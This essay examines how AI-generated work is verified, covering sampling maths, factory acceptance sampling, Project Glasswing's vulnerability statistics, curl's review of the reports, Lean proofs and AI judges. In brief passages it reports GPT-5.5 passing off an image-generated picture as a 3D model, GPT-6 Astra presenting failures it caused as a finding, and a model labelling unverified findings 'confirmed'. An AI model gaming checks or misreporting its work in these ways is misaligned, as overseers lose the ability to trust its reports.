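The five checks moved the reader of the 80-claim report only from 50% to 53%, while the pass rate rose from 61% to 94%. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think that quality had improved, when the reports had merely become longer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because AI systems easily produce long documents, and each extra true claim makes the checks less likely to catch a false one.

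Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims that people have labelled as supported by evidence or not. They assembled reports from these claims, 1,000 good and 1,000 bad for each setting, and checked each report 20 times, choosing the claims to check at random each time. On FEVEROUS, with two false claims in each bad report and five claims checked each time, lengthening the reports from 10 claims to 80 raised the bad-pass rate from 0.220 to 0.880 and lowered the predictive value of a pass from 0.820 to 0.532. The results on FEVER were nearly identical.

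The close match between the experiment and the formula is not strong evidence about real reports. The researchers fixed the number of false claims, sampled at random and used the labels as a perfect checker, so the results could hardly have differed from the formula. Counting the errors in real AI-written reports of different lengths would be more informative, because the results depend on how the number of errors grows with length.

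If the number of false claims stays at two, holding trust at 80% takes five checks in a 10-claim report and 40 in an 80-claim report. Holding it at 90% takes seven and 53. For long reports, the number of checks needed is roughly

*b* = (*n* / *f*) × ln(1 / *q*),

where *q* is the highest bad-pass rate that the reader will accept. The work grows in proportion to the length of the report, and it is greatest when false claims are few. If a fifth of the claims in every bad report are false, so that an 80-claim report contains 16 false claims, five checks still leave trust at 76%. A report that is almost entirely correct is the hardest to clear by sampling.

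The more harm a mistake would do, the more confident a reader needs to be before accepting a report. If accepting a good report gains *V* and accepting a bad one loses *L*, the reader should accept when the chance that the report is good is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*). If a good report is worth $100 and a bad one costs $400, the threshold is 400/500, or 80%. Five clean checks are enough to meet that threshold for the 10-claim report, but not nearly enough for the 80-claim one.

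Checking everything in a short document may save time overall. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in AI-written drafts and had an AI reviewer check them, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and caught every planted error, so it saved time on average whenever the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the reviewer could look up only one line, it found the faulty one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a line picked at random.

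If the checker misses some errors, a pass is less informative than Bańka and Chudziak's formula suggests. With 10 claims, two of them false, and five checks, a checker who recognises a false claim only 80% of the time raises the chance that a bad report passes from 22% to 34%, and trust after a pass falls from 82% to 75%. An experienced checker who checks the most doubtful claims first may catch more errors than random sampling would. The formula does not apply in that case, so the checker would have to estimate from past results how often bad reports pass.

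The model also assumes that a report of any length has a 50% chance of being good, which seems doubtful. Suppose instead that each claim has a known 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. If a 10-claim report passes five checks, the chance that its five unchecked claims are all true is 0.98⁵, or 90%. For an 80-claim report with 75 unchecked claims, the chance is 0.98⁷⁵, or 22%. The reader learns nothing about the unchecked claims from the five checks, because the error rate is already known and the errors are independent. Checking a sample is useful when the claims have something in common that the reader does not yet know, such as how careful their author was.

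### Sampling in factories

Manufacturers have dealt with this problem for about a century. A factory cannot test every bullet, because firing a bullet uses it up. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch, or lot, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. According to *NIST's What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute's handbook, the American military used the method on bullets during the Second World War.

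Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) aims to protect buyers from defective lots with as little inspection as possible. Its sampling rules involve two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that is just bad enough to be unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot of the factory's normal quality fails the sample, after which somebody has to inspect the whole lot.

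Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give the example of a lot of 1,000 pieces whose buyer will tolerate at most 3% defective. The factory normally produces 0.45% defective. An inspector could test 75 pieces and allow no defects, or test 170 and allow up to two. Both plans hold the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective, at 10%. If a lot fails, the inspector tests the rest of it. The 75-piece plan fails 29% of normal lots, so the inspector tests an average of 340 pieces a lot. The 170-piece plan fails only 4% of them and averages 205. The larger sample saves work overall because fewer good lots fail by chance and need full testing.

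In Dodge and Romig's tables, when the tolerance is 5% and the factory makes almost no defects, the same sample of 75 pieces, with one defect allowed, serves for lots of 2,001 to 100,000 pieces. This seems to contradict Bańka and Chudziak because the two pairs define a bad batch differently. Dodge and Romig define it by the percentage of defects, so a lot fifty times as large can have fifty times as many defects, and a sample of the same size finds them just as easily. Bańka and Chudziak hold the number of false claims fixed, so those claims become harder to find as the report grows.

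The right choice depends on how people use the output. If a company has AI label a million product photographs and each label matters separately, an error rate of 1% may be acceptable, and a modest sample is enough however many photographs there are. If a mathematical argument has 80 steps and one false step invalidates it, the number of errors matters, and checking only five steps is nearly worthless. Dodge and Romig themselves doubted that sampling was suitable for work of the second kind. They wrote that it may not suit vital characteristics that an inspector can feasibly check on every piece.

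They also advised that each lot contain only pieces made under essentially the same conditions, since otherwise checking some pieces may reveal little about the others. For AI output, this suggests keeping separate records for each model, task and set of instructions, because a hundred clean checks on last month's model are weak evidence about this month's.

The consumer's risk, which corresponds to Bańka and Chudziak's *q*, is the chance that a bad lot passes, but a buyer most wants to know the chance that a lot that has passed is bad. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) calculated this second probability for lots that only just pass, with exactly as many defects in the sample as the rules allow. With the small samples that an international standard recommends where buyers tolerate many defects, the chance that such a lot exceeded the defect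 limit was close to 1.

When a batch fails inspection, Dodge and Romig require somebody to inspect every remaining piece. They found that the expense pushed manufacturers to find and remove the cause of the defects. Someone who uses AI to generate a bad report in a minute and sends it to a volunteer feels no such pressure. In a 1942 remark quoted by NIST, Dodge also recommended inspecting more where a characteristic is important and less where past quality has been good. A software project could easily apply this to its reporters by checking every claim from newcomers and only a sample from people whose earlier reports proved correct.

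### Measuring what the ranking missed

A team that checks only its highest-ranked candidates learns the precision near the top of the list but almost nothing about the candidates it didn't check. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how misleading this can be in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their example, doctors scan 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and the biopsies find cancer in five.

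Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the true recall is about 67/117, or 57%.

This correction works only if the people who had biopsies were typical of their group, which is why the unflagged sample should be random. The sample also needs to be large, because a single patient in a study of 500 can change the corrected recall by ten points or more. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none 100%.

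The screen at the start of this section would be even harder to measure. It rejected 8,600 candidates, of which 50 were real. If the team checks 100 of the rejects at random, it has a 56% chance of finding no real ones, which would wrongly suggest that the screen catches everything. Finding none in 100 is compatible with up to about 3% of the rejects being real, or some 250 missed flaws, which would put recall as low as 64%. A sample of 1,000 would turn up about six real ones and give a usable estimate, but the team can make only a tenth as many checks. Even the larger sample would miss every flaw that the scanner never reported.

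Sampling within score bands can make better use of the checks. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions, is confident about 9,000 of them and wrong on 5% of those, and is unsure about 1,000 and wrong on 40% of those. A reviewer who checks only the unsure answers will find errors quickly but never see the 450 confident errors, which are more than half of the total of 850. If the reviewer samples both bands at random and weights each by its size, the estimate comes out right on average:

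0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on AI models' answers to exam questions with known correct answers. The models' stated confidence was often too high, but this did not bias the estimates, because the method uses confidence only to sort answers into bands. With 200 checks on GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was about 80.5%, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got more checks. It was 4.6 points when every band got the same number, because too many checks went to bands with few answers.

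The US tax authority uses both targeted and random audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). It targets people who probably owe money, and separately audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much non-compliance there is and to train the model that ranks tax returns by risk. A model trained only on targeted audits would have little chance of learning to detect kinds of evasion that it already ranked low. Critics object that random audits burden honest people and neglect areas where the authority knows it has a problem.

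Random checks on flaw reports have a similar drawback. In the running example, about one in three checks on candidates that passed the screen finds a real flaw, compared with about one in 172 checks on rejected candidates. Moving 10 of the 100 checks to the rejects would therefore miss about three real flaws and find, on average, 0.06 in their place. A volunteer project that already has a year's backlog of promising reports could do little with a better estimate of what it was missing, so it can reasonably use every check on the top of the list. A company that deletes whatever its screen rejects needs the random sample, as do lawyers who must show that the documents their software discarded were irrelevant, because nobody is likely to look at that material again.

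## Confirming that a reported software flaw is real

A software flaw report that passes a quick screen still needs a careful check. That check has several parts, and a report can pass some and fail others, so two competent people can agree on how the program behaves but disagree on whether the report is valid. Much of the argument over Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes from disagreements of this kind.

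### What the checker has to establish

The checker first has to establish whether the problem occurs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, so some candidates are only guesses. Many of the flaws Anthropic has published are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. These often crash the program, so they are easy to recognise. A faulty identity check doesn't cause a crash, so the checker has to test whether the program accepts something it should refuse. For example, Claude found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

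A working attack can quickly confirm that a reported flaw is real. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls a report with a real exploit attached "basically job done for an engineer".

The checker then asks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Claude found that a client of the PostgreSQL database could make the server call one function endlessly by alternating between two kinds of encryption request. The client did not have to log in first, so anyone able to connect could attack the server. The same fault would matter much less in a function that only the server's owner can call.

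Even a fault that outsiders can reach is a vulnerability only if it crosses the program's security boundary, the line between what the program trusts and what it has to withstand. For example, runc runs software in containers, which are supposed to be isolated from the host machine. Claude found that a container image could write to the host's files, which crosses that boundary.

Some faults have effects too trivial or unlikely to count as vulnerabilities, and maintainers treat them as ordinary bugs. The threshold is partly a matter of policy. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team has been gradually raising its requirements for even a low-severity vulnerability. He also finds that AI tends to report bugs that no user has ever run into.

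Finally, somebody else may already have reported or fixed the flaw. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Glasswing since its launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, which he describes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

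Anyone with a copy of the code can try to reproduce a problem, and can often work out whether an attacker could reach it. Whether the problem counts as a security flaw depends on what the maintainers intend the program to withstand, and whether it has already been reported depends on what other people have told them in private. An outside reviewer can make a good guess at both, but the maintainers may still overrule it.

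### Project Glasswing from May to November

Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes counts for each stage. The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that these counts leave out what Anthropic's partners find in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems in the first month or so, and its team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

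Six outside security firms review open-source findings for Anthropic and write up the confirmed ones for the maintainers. A finding counts as "valid" if the firm judges it a real bug, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the security boundary or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic says it learns the maintainers' view only after they receive the report. It also accepts that firms sometimes misjudge a finding, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

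By 22 May 2026, Claude had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection holds only if the checked findings were typical of the rest.

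The next table covers findings of every severity. The August review figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the August totals for candidates and patches come from Garrity.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
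| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 4,576 (91.4%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Judged not valid | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| Not yet reviewed | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The valid rate rose between August and November, but this is poor evidence that Claude's findings improved. The firms reviewed 1,368 more findings in that time, while the number judged valid rose by 1,433, which new reviews alone cannot explain. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. Either somebody changed earlier verdicts or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's published notes on changes between updates do not mention either.

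By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of these. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 (63%) to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Unreviewed reports were already the majority in May, at 1,129 of 1,596.

The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, over three times the number of reviewed findings that Anthropic had reported. Some of the unreported ones were already known, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them, so there is a queue for reporting as well as for review. The share of reports that maintainers had answered also fell, from 91% by May to 71% by November.

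### How long the unreviewed findings would take

In the 68 days between the August and November counts, the firms reviewed 1,368 findings, or about 20 a day. Claude produced 11,813 new candidates in the same period, or about 174 a day. At that pace, the findings still waiting on 2 November would take

31,590 / 20.1 = about 1,570 days, or 4.3 years,

even if Claude produced nothing more. To clear them within one year while new ones kept arriving, the firms would have to review about 260 a day, thirteen times as many as they did.

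The estimate depends heavily on which months it uses. From May to August, the firms reviewed 3,108 findings, about 32 a day, and nearly kept up with the 3,134 new candidates that arrived. At that pace, reviewing the November backlog would take 2.7 years. In June, Garrity had estimated 2.4 years from the number of reports Anthropic was sending to maintainers. Anthropic sent most of those reports without outside review, so Garrity's figure measured how fast Anthropic could send findings, not how fast anyone could check them.

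The 31,590 also includes findings that no outside firm is likely to review. Anthropic has already sent 3,225 findings to maintainers unreviewed, and subtracting them shortens the 4.3 years to 3.9. The maintainers have to do those checks instead. Other candidates will turn out to be duplicates, or maintainers will happen to fix them while changing the code for other reasons. Anthropic gives priority to findings rated high or critical, and it could reasonably decide that the least serious ones do not justify a paid review.

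Anthropic has begun to act on that last possibility. In October it offered to send unreviewed reports to any suitable project that signed up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The queue for outside review could therefore shrink without anyone checking more flaws.

### Two ways of counting the results

On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixed flaws. Anthropic had reported 629 a week earlier. Both numbers come from Anthropic's records, and both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. KIberblick, which noted VulnCheck's interest, itself runs a flaw-finding service.

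VulnCheck relied on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its details, a string of characters computed from the details that cannot be turned back into them. After the secrecy period, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they have not been altered. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real. It also does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records.

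On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides them into 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 217 fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Poireault describes the 5,276 findings in the first three groups as validated vulnerabilities. This description is too generous to Anthropic, because those findings include thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked.

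Maintainers have since released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. According to KIberblick, these include the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the full details and updates the ledger only occasionally. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment and had no reply by publication.

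The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, as the ledger total rose from 202 to 217. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low, because it found 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE when they release a fix. However, some of the 442 may concern flaws outside the ledger.

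| What the share measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed findings that were valid | 6,009 / 6,376 | 94.2% |
| All candidates that firms had confirmed as valid | 6,009 / 37,966 | 15.8% |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 / 5,087 | 12.4% |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 217 / 7,349 | 3.0% |
| All candidates marked fixed in the ledger | 217 / 37,966 | 0.6% |

VulnCheck calls the last comparison, its harshest, "a staggering failure". But maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 13% of its candidates. The 0.6% fairly measures how little of Claude's output had led to a recorded repair. The 12.4% is a better measure of whether maintainers find the reports worth acting on, though it is still too low to show that they do. Many of the reports were recent, however, and a maintainer who has not yet written a patch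 may still agree that the flaw is real.

In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody outside the company already knew of the bug, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn" instead. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to its findings, the more likely other people were to find and fix the same flaws first. It took the jump in duplicates from 2 to over 1,600 as confirmation, which Anthropic's definitions do not support. The warning may still be right, but the evidence for it would have to come from the 419 withdrawn entries and the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic.

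Anthropic sent maintainers some bugs more than once. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By 2 November it had lowered that total to 3,225, after removing many reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers had already received the removed reports, roughly a third of the October total, and some maintainers had presumably spent time on them.

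VulnCheck also asks how the valid rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. This was possible partly because the rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the candidates, so mistakes in the unreviewed reports cannot lower it. Within that 17%, a bug that somebody had already reported still counts as valid. The rate measures how often Claude's more serious findings describe real bugs, but not how many reports a maintainer will find new and worth fixing.

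Those two measures gave different results in Anthropic's test of its scanner. According to Pogorelec, professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. One was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for a report. By the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 (99%) were valid, but only 85 (88%) would count for a maintainer who wants to hear only about new flaws.

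VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because Anthropic reported them privately to keep them from attackers. For now, though, it counts against the more alarming claims made when Glasswing launched.

KIberblick, whose service checks every finding before a maintainer sees it, says a larger share of its reported flaws get fixed than Anthropic's. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. It reported an average of eight flaws per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports each project received may not explain Anthropic's lower share. KIberblick credits its checking, but it may also have picked more responsive projects or easier flaws, and its sample is small.

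### What curl's team made of the reports

The curl team has checked two batches of Anthropic's findings and published the results. The first came in May, when somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the team a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg reports that he and his colleagues spent several hours on the five. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as just a bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explains.

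The model had re-read the source code before labelling each finding confirmed. Re-reading can show that the code behaves as the report describes, but the report's readers also needed to know whether curl is meant to behave differently. The report also listed about twenty problems that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

The second batch arrived on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports that no person had reviewed. Each described a supposed vulnerability, one rated medium and 44 rated low. VulnCheck cited an early count by Stenberg, in which curl had rejected 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. By 18 November the team had reached an initial verdict on all 45:

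| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

By the final count, curl had agreed that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but had decided that 40 (89%) did not describe a vulnerability. The 91% figure is very close to the valid rates Anthropic publishes and is based on nearly the same test, since the outside firms also count a real bug as valid even when the maintainers would not treat it as a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

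This makes the two companies' claims compatible, but it does not confirm Anthropic's 94.2% valid rate, because the firms and the curl team looked at very different findings. Anthropic's ledger includes 1,868 findings that an outside firm had reviewed and rated, and Claude had rated only 34 of them low. At curl, 44 of the 45 findings were low. The firms' verdicts are therefore weak evidence of how often a finding that Claude rates low will turn out to be a vulnerability. VulnCheck used the curl results to question Anthropic's valid rate, but those results are likewise weak evidence of how often findings that Claude rates higher are valid.

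curl is also an unusually hard program in which to find new vulnerabilities. Before the May scan, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes there in less than a year. With most of the easier flaws gone, a larger share of what a scanner reports will be something else, even if the scanner is as accurate as before. The team's stricter standard must have lowered the number of confirmed vulnerabilities too. Stenberg reports that about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 were just bugs, compared with 80% in this batch, but cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the new standard.

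Other maintainers may have a better experience. Arapov considers Anthropic's reports to OpenSSL, including unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. OpenSSL is an encryption library, so a bug there may be more likely to put security at risk. A project that has been scrutinised less than either program would probably find more serious flaws among its reports.

Even the correct reports took the curl team a lot of work. Stenberg found them far too long, regardless of how complex the problem was. They came with code to reproduce the problem and often a suggested patch, but someone usually still had to study the report and write the fix. When he published the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code, and the change would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

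## When machines do the checking

The model that labelled five curl findings "confirmed" in May had only reread the source code, so the label was just its judgement. If it had supplied an attack that crashed curl, the maintainers could have repeated the attack and seen that the fault was real.

A machine check relies either on an outside test, which gives the same result whoever did the work, or on a model's judgement. Where no outside test exists, a second model usually reads the work and gives a verdict. Both kinds of check cost much less than an expert's time, so both look like ways to check more findings, but they fail in different ways.

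### Tests that run

A proof of concept shows that one fault occurs, but people must still decide whether it matters. A test suite, which is a collection of inputs each paired with the correct output, covers more of a program's behaviour. A computer runs the program on every input and lists the mismatches, often within minutes, so programmers can repeat the check after each change. However, the suite covers only the cases somebody thought of. For example, a library might fine people whose books are more than 14 days late and test its software with books 10 and 20 days late. A program that wrongly starts charging at 14 days would pass both tests.

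If one model writes both the program and its tests, a misreading of the library's rule can end up in both, and every test will pass. The expected outputs have to come from another source, such as the written rules or an older version of the program that people trust. Tests of machine-written patches have the same weakness.

A test can also examine the wrong thing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance design job in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the actual model was crude and untextured. Anyone who checked only the picture would have accepted the job. The Center still considers human judges necessary, though it has built an AI judge that opens the delivered files in real applications, as a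 client would.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematicians have the strictest outside test. Lean, a formal language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms and results already proved. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the startup Axiom uses Lean. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Lean and writes a proof. A separate checker then verifies each step, and mathematicians write an explanation for human readers.

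Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the word "sorry", which makes unfinished proofs easy to spot. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that the word appeared nowhere in the accompanying Lean code. A careful reader also looks for extra axioms, because a false one would allow a proof of anything. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

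A certificate like this shows that an argument is valid without anyone having to follow it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a page by the Italian company noze, contrasts the August results with one from May that a group of experts had read and vouched for. It also notes that each certificate after the first requires far fewer resources.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement says what people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero. If whoever translates this claim into Lean writes balances as natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof, even if the bank's software lets everybody overdraw. Many people will read the few lines that state a famous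 problem, but a specialised result may depend on pages of new definitions that hardly anyone has a reason to read.

A correct statement may also be weaker than its announcement. OpenAI published a Lean version of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, so anyone can check the mathematics by machine. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the company's announcement suggested. Lean also does not check who deserves credit. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, writes that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the August proofs.

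When machine-checkable certificates cover only part of the output, people still have a lot to read. Suppose a company publishes 500 AI-written papers, 200 of them with complete Lean proofs. Specialists have to read the arguments in the other 300, which would take one person about six years at a week per paper. A tired reader could also miss a sign error on page 30 that a complete formal proof would have exposed.

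### Models as judges

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on an especially difficult case, judging research ideas. A Claude model wrote 135 AI safety research proposals for the test. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

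The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite in 60% of pairs. Scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, matched the first researcher's choices an estimated 77% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's 60% is only about two standard errors above chance, and the best of 19 models could plausibly score that high by guessing. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computing time to think, which suggests some real ability.

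Baig and colleagues found two sources of error that had little to do with the quality of the proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals in a pair could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

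The test measures agreement with experienced people, who may be wrong. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time when all their preferences were counted, regardless of confidence. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Longer reviews might improve the scores of both, but would also take more of the expert time that an AI judge is meant to save.

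Proofs are easier to judge than research ideas, but a model's opinion of a proof is still much weaker evidence than a Lean certificate. An earlier OpenAI model attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the company used an exchange between that model and ChatGPT partly to verify the attempts. After experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct and accepted that one it had been confident in was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

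Models also have trouble judging their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The numbers were right, so recalculating them would not have exposed the mistake. A reviewer had to ask why so many answers were missing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

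Models also tend to rate their own writing more highly than a neutral person would, so a firm that let a model choose between its own draft and another might discard the better one. Using a more capable judge may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on research by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who gave 20 models pairs of answers built to be equally good, so that a judge that consistently preferred its own answer had to be biased. The more capable models were no fairer, and in some comparisons they were less fair. One explanation is that models tend to give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own writing. Having judges score several separate qualities reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

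The bias may extend to related models. Many models learn from text that another company's model wrote, and Tech Times describes evidence that a judge favours models that learned from its own output. But in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models that scored stories favoured their own family only slightly. The bias may differ between stories and factual answers. Anyone who relies on an AI judge would do better to measure its bias on their own kind of work than to use a figure from either study.

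### When two checkers make the same mistake

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to add another. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 5% of false findings. If their mistakes are independent, both accept

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of the false findings. If they fail on exactly the same findings, both accept 5%, and the second checker has achieved nothing.

Real checkers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose every checker wrongly accepts some of the same false findings, perhaps because judging them requires information that none of the models has, and the checkers' other mistakes are independent. Each checker still wrongly accepts 5% of false findings in total.

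| False findings that fool every checker | Two checkers both accept | Three checkers all accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 4% | 4.01% | 4.00% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

If two checkers share a blind spot of only 1%, they let through more than four times as many false findings as the independent calculation predicts, and a third checker barely helps. A less accurate second checker can help more if it makes different mistakes. If the first checker wrongly accepts 5% of false findings and the second wrongly accepts 20%, independently of the first, both accept only 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. In the table's third case, adding a second checker with a 5% error rate only reduces the total to 4%.

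Catalini and colleagues, who modelled the costs of automating and verifying work, warn that AI checking can create false confidence for this reason. A manager who sees two approvals and assumes an error rate of 0.25% may decide to stop paying for a human check. If the real rate is 5%, twenty times as many bad findings get through as the manager expects. Agreement between the checkers would not reveal this, since checkers with the same blind spot miss the same errors and still agree.

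People try to make checkers independent by using models from different companies, although those models may have learned from much the same text. They can also give the checkers different evidence. For example, another model reading the same code might well have approved curl's three false positives from May, while one that had also read curl's documentation could have rejected them. A third way is to have one of the checkers run the program, because whether it crashes doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is.

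The studies of self-preference show whether a judge scores its own or a related model's answers too highly. They don't measure how well these methods work, because two fair judges could still miss the same sign error. A team can measure how often two checkers make the same mistake by giving both of them 1,000 findings that it knows to be false. If each wrongly accepts 50, chance alone would lead them to accept two or three of the same findings. If they accept 30 of the same findings, the second checker catches only 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes.

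Requiring both checkers to approve a finding also rejects some real flaws. If each checker accepts 90% of real flaws and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 81%. The team could send disagreements to a person instead of rejecting them. With 500 real findings and 500 false ones, the checkers would disagree on about 138. That is far fewer than 1,000 to review, but it may still be more than a small team can handle.

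### When true findings become rare

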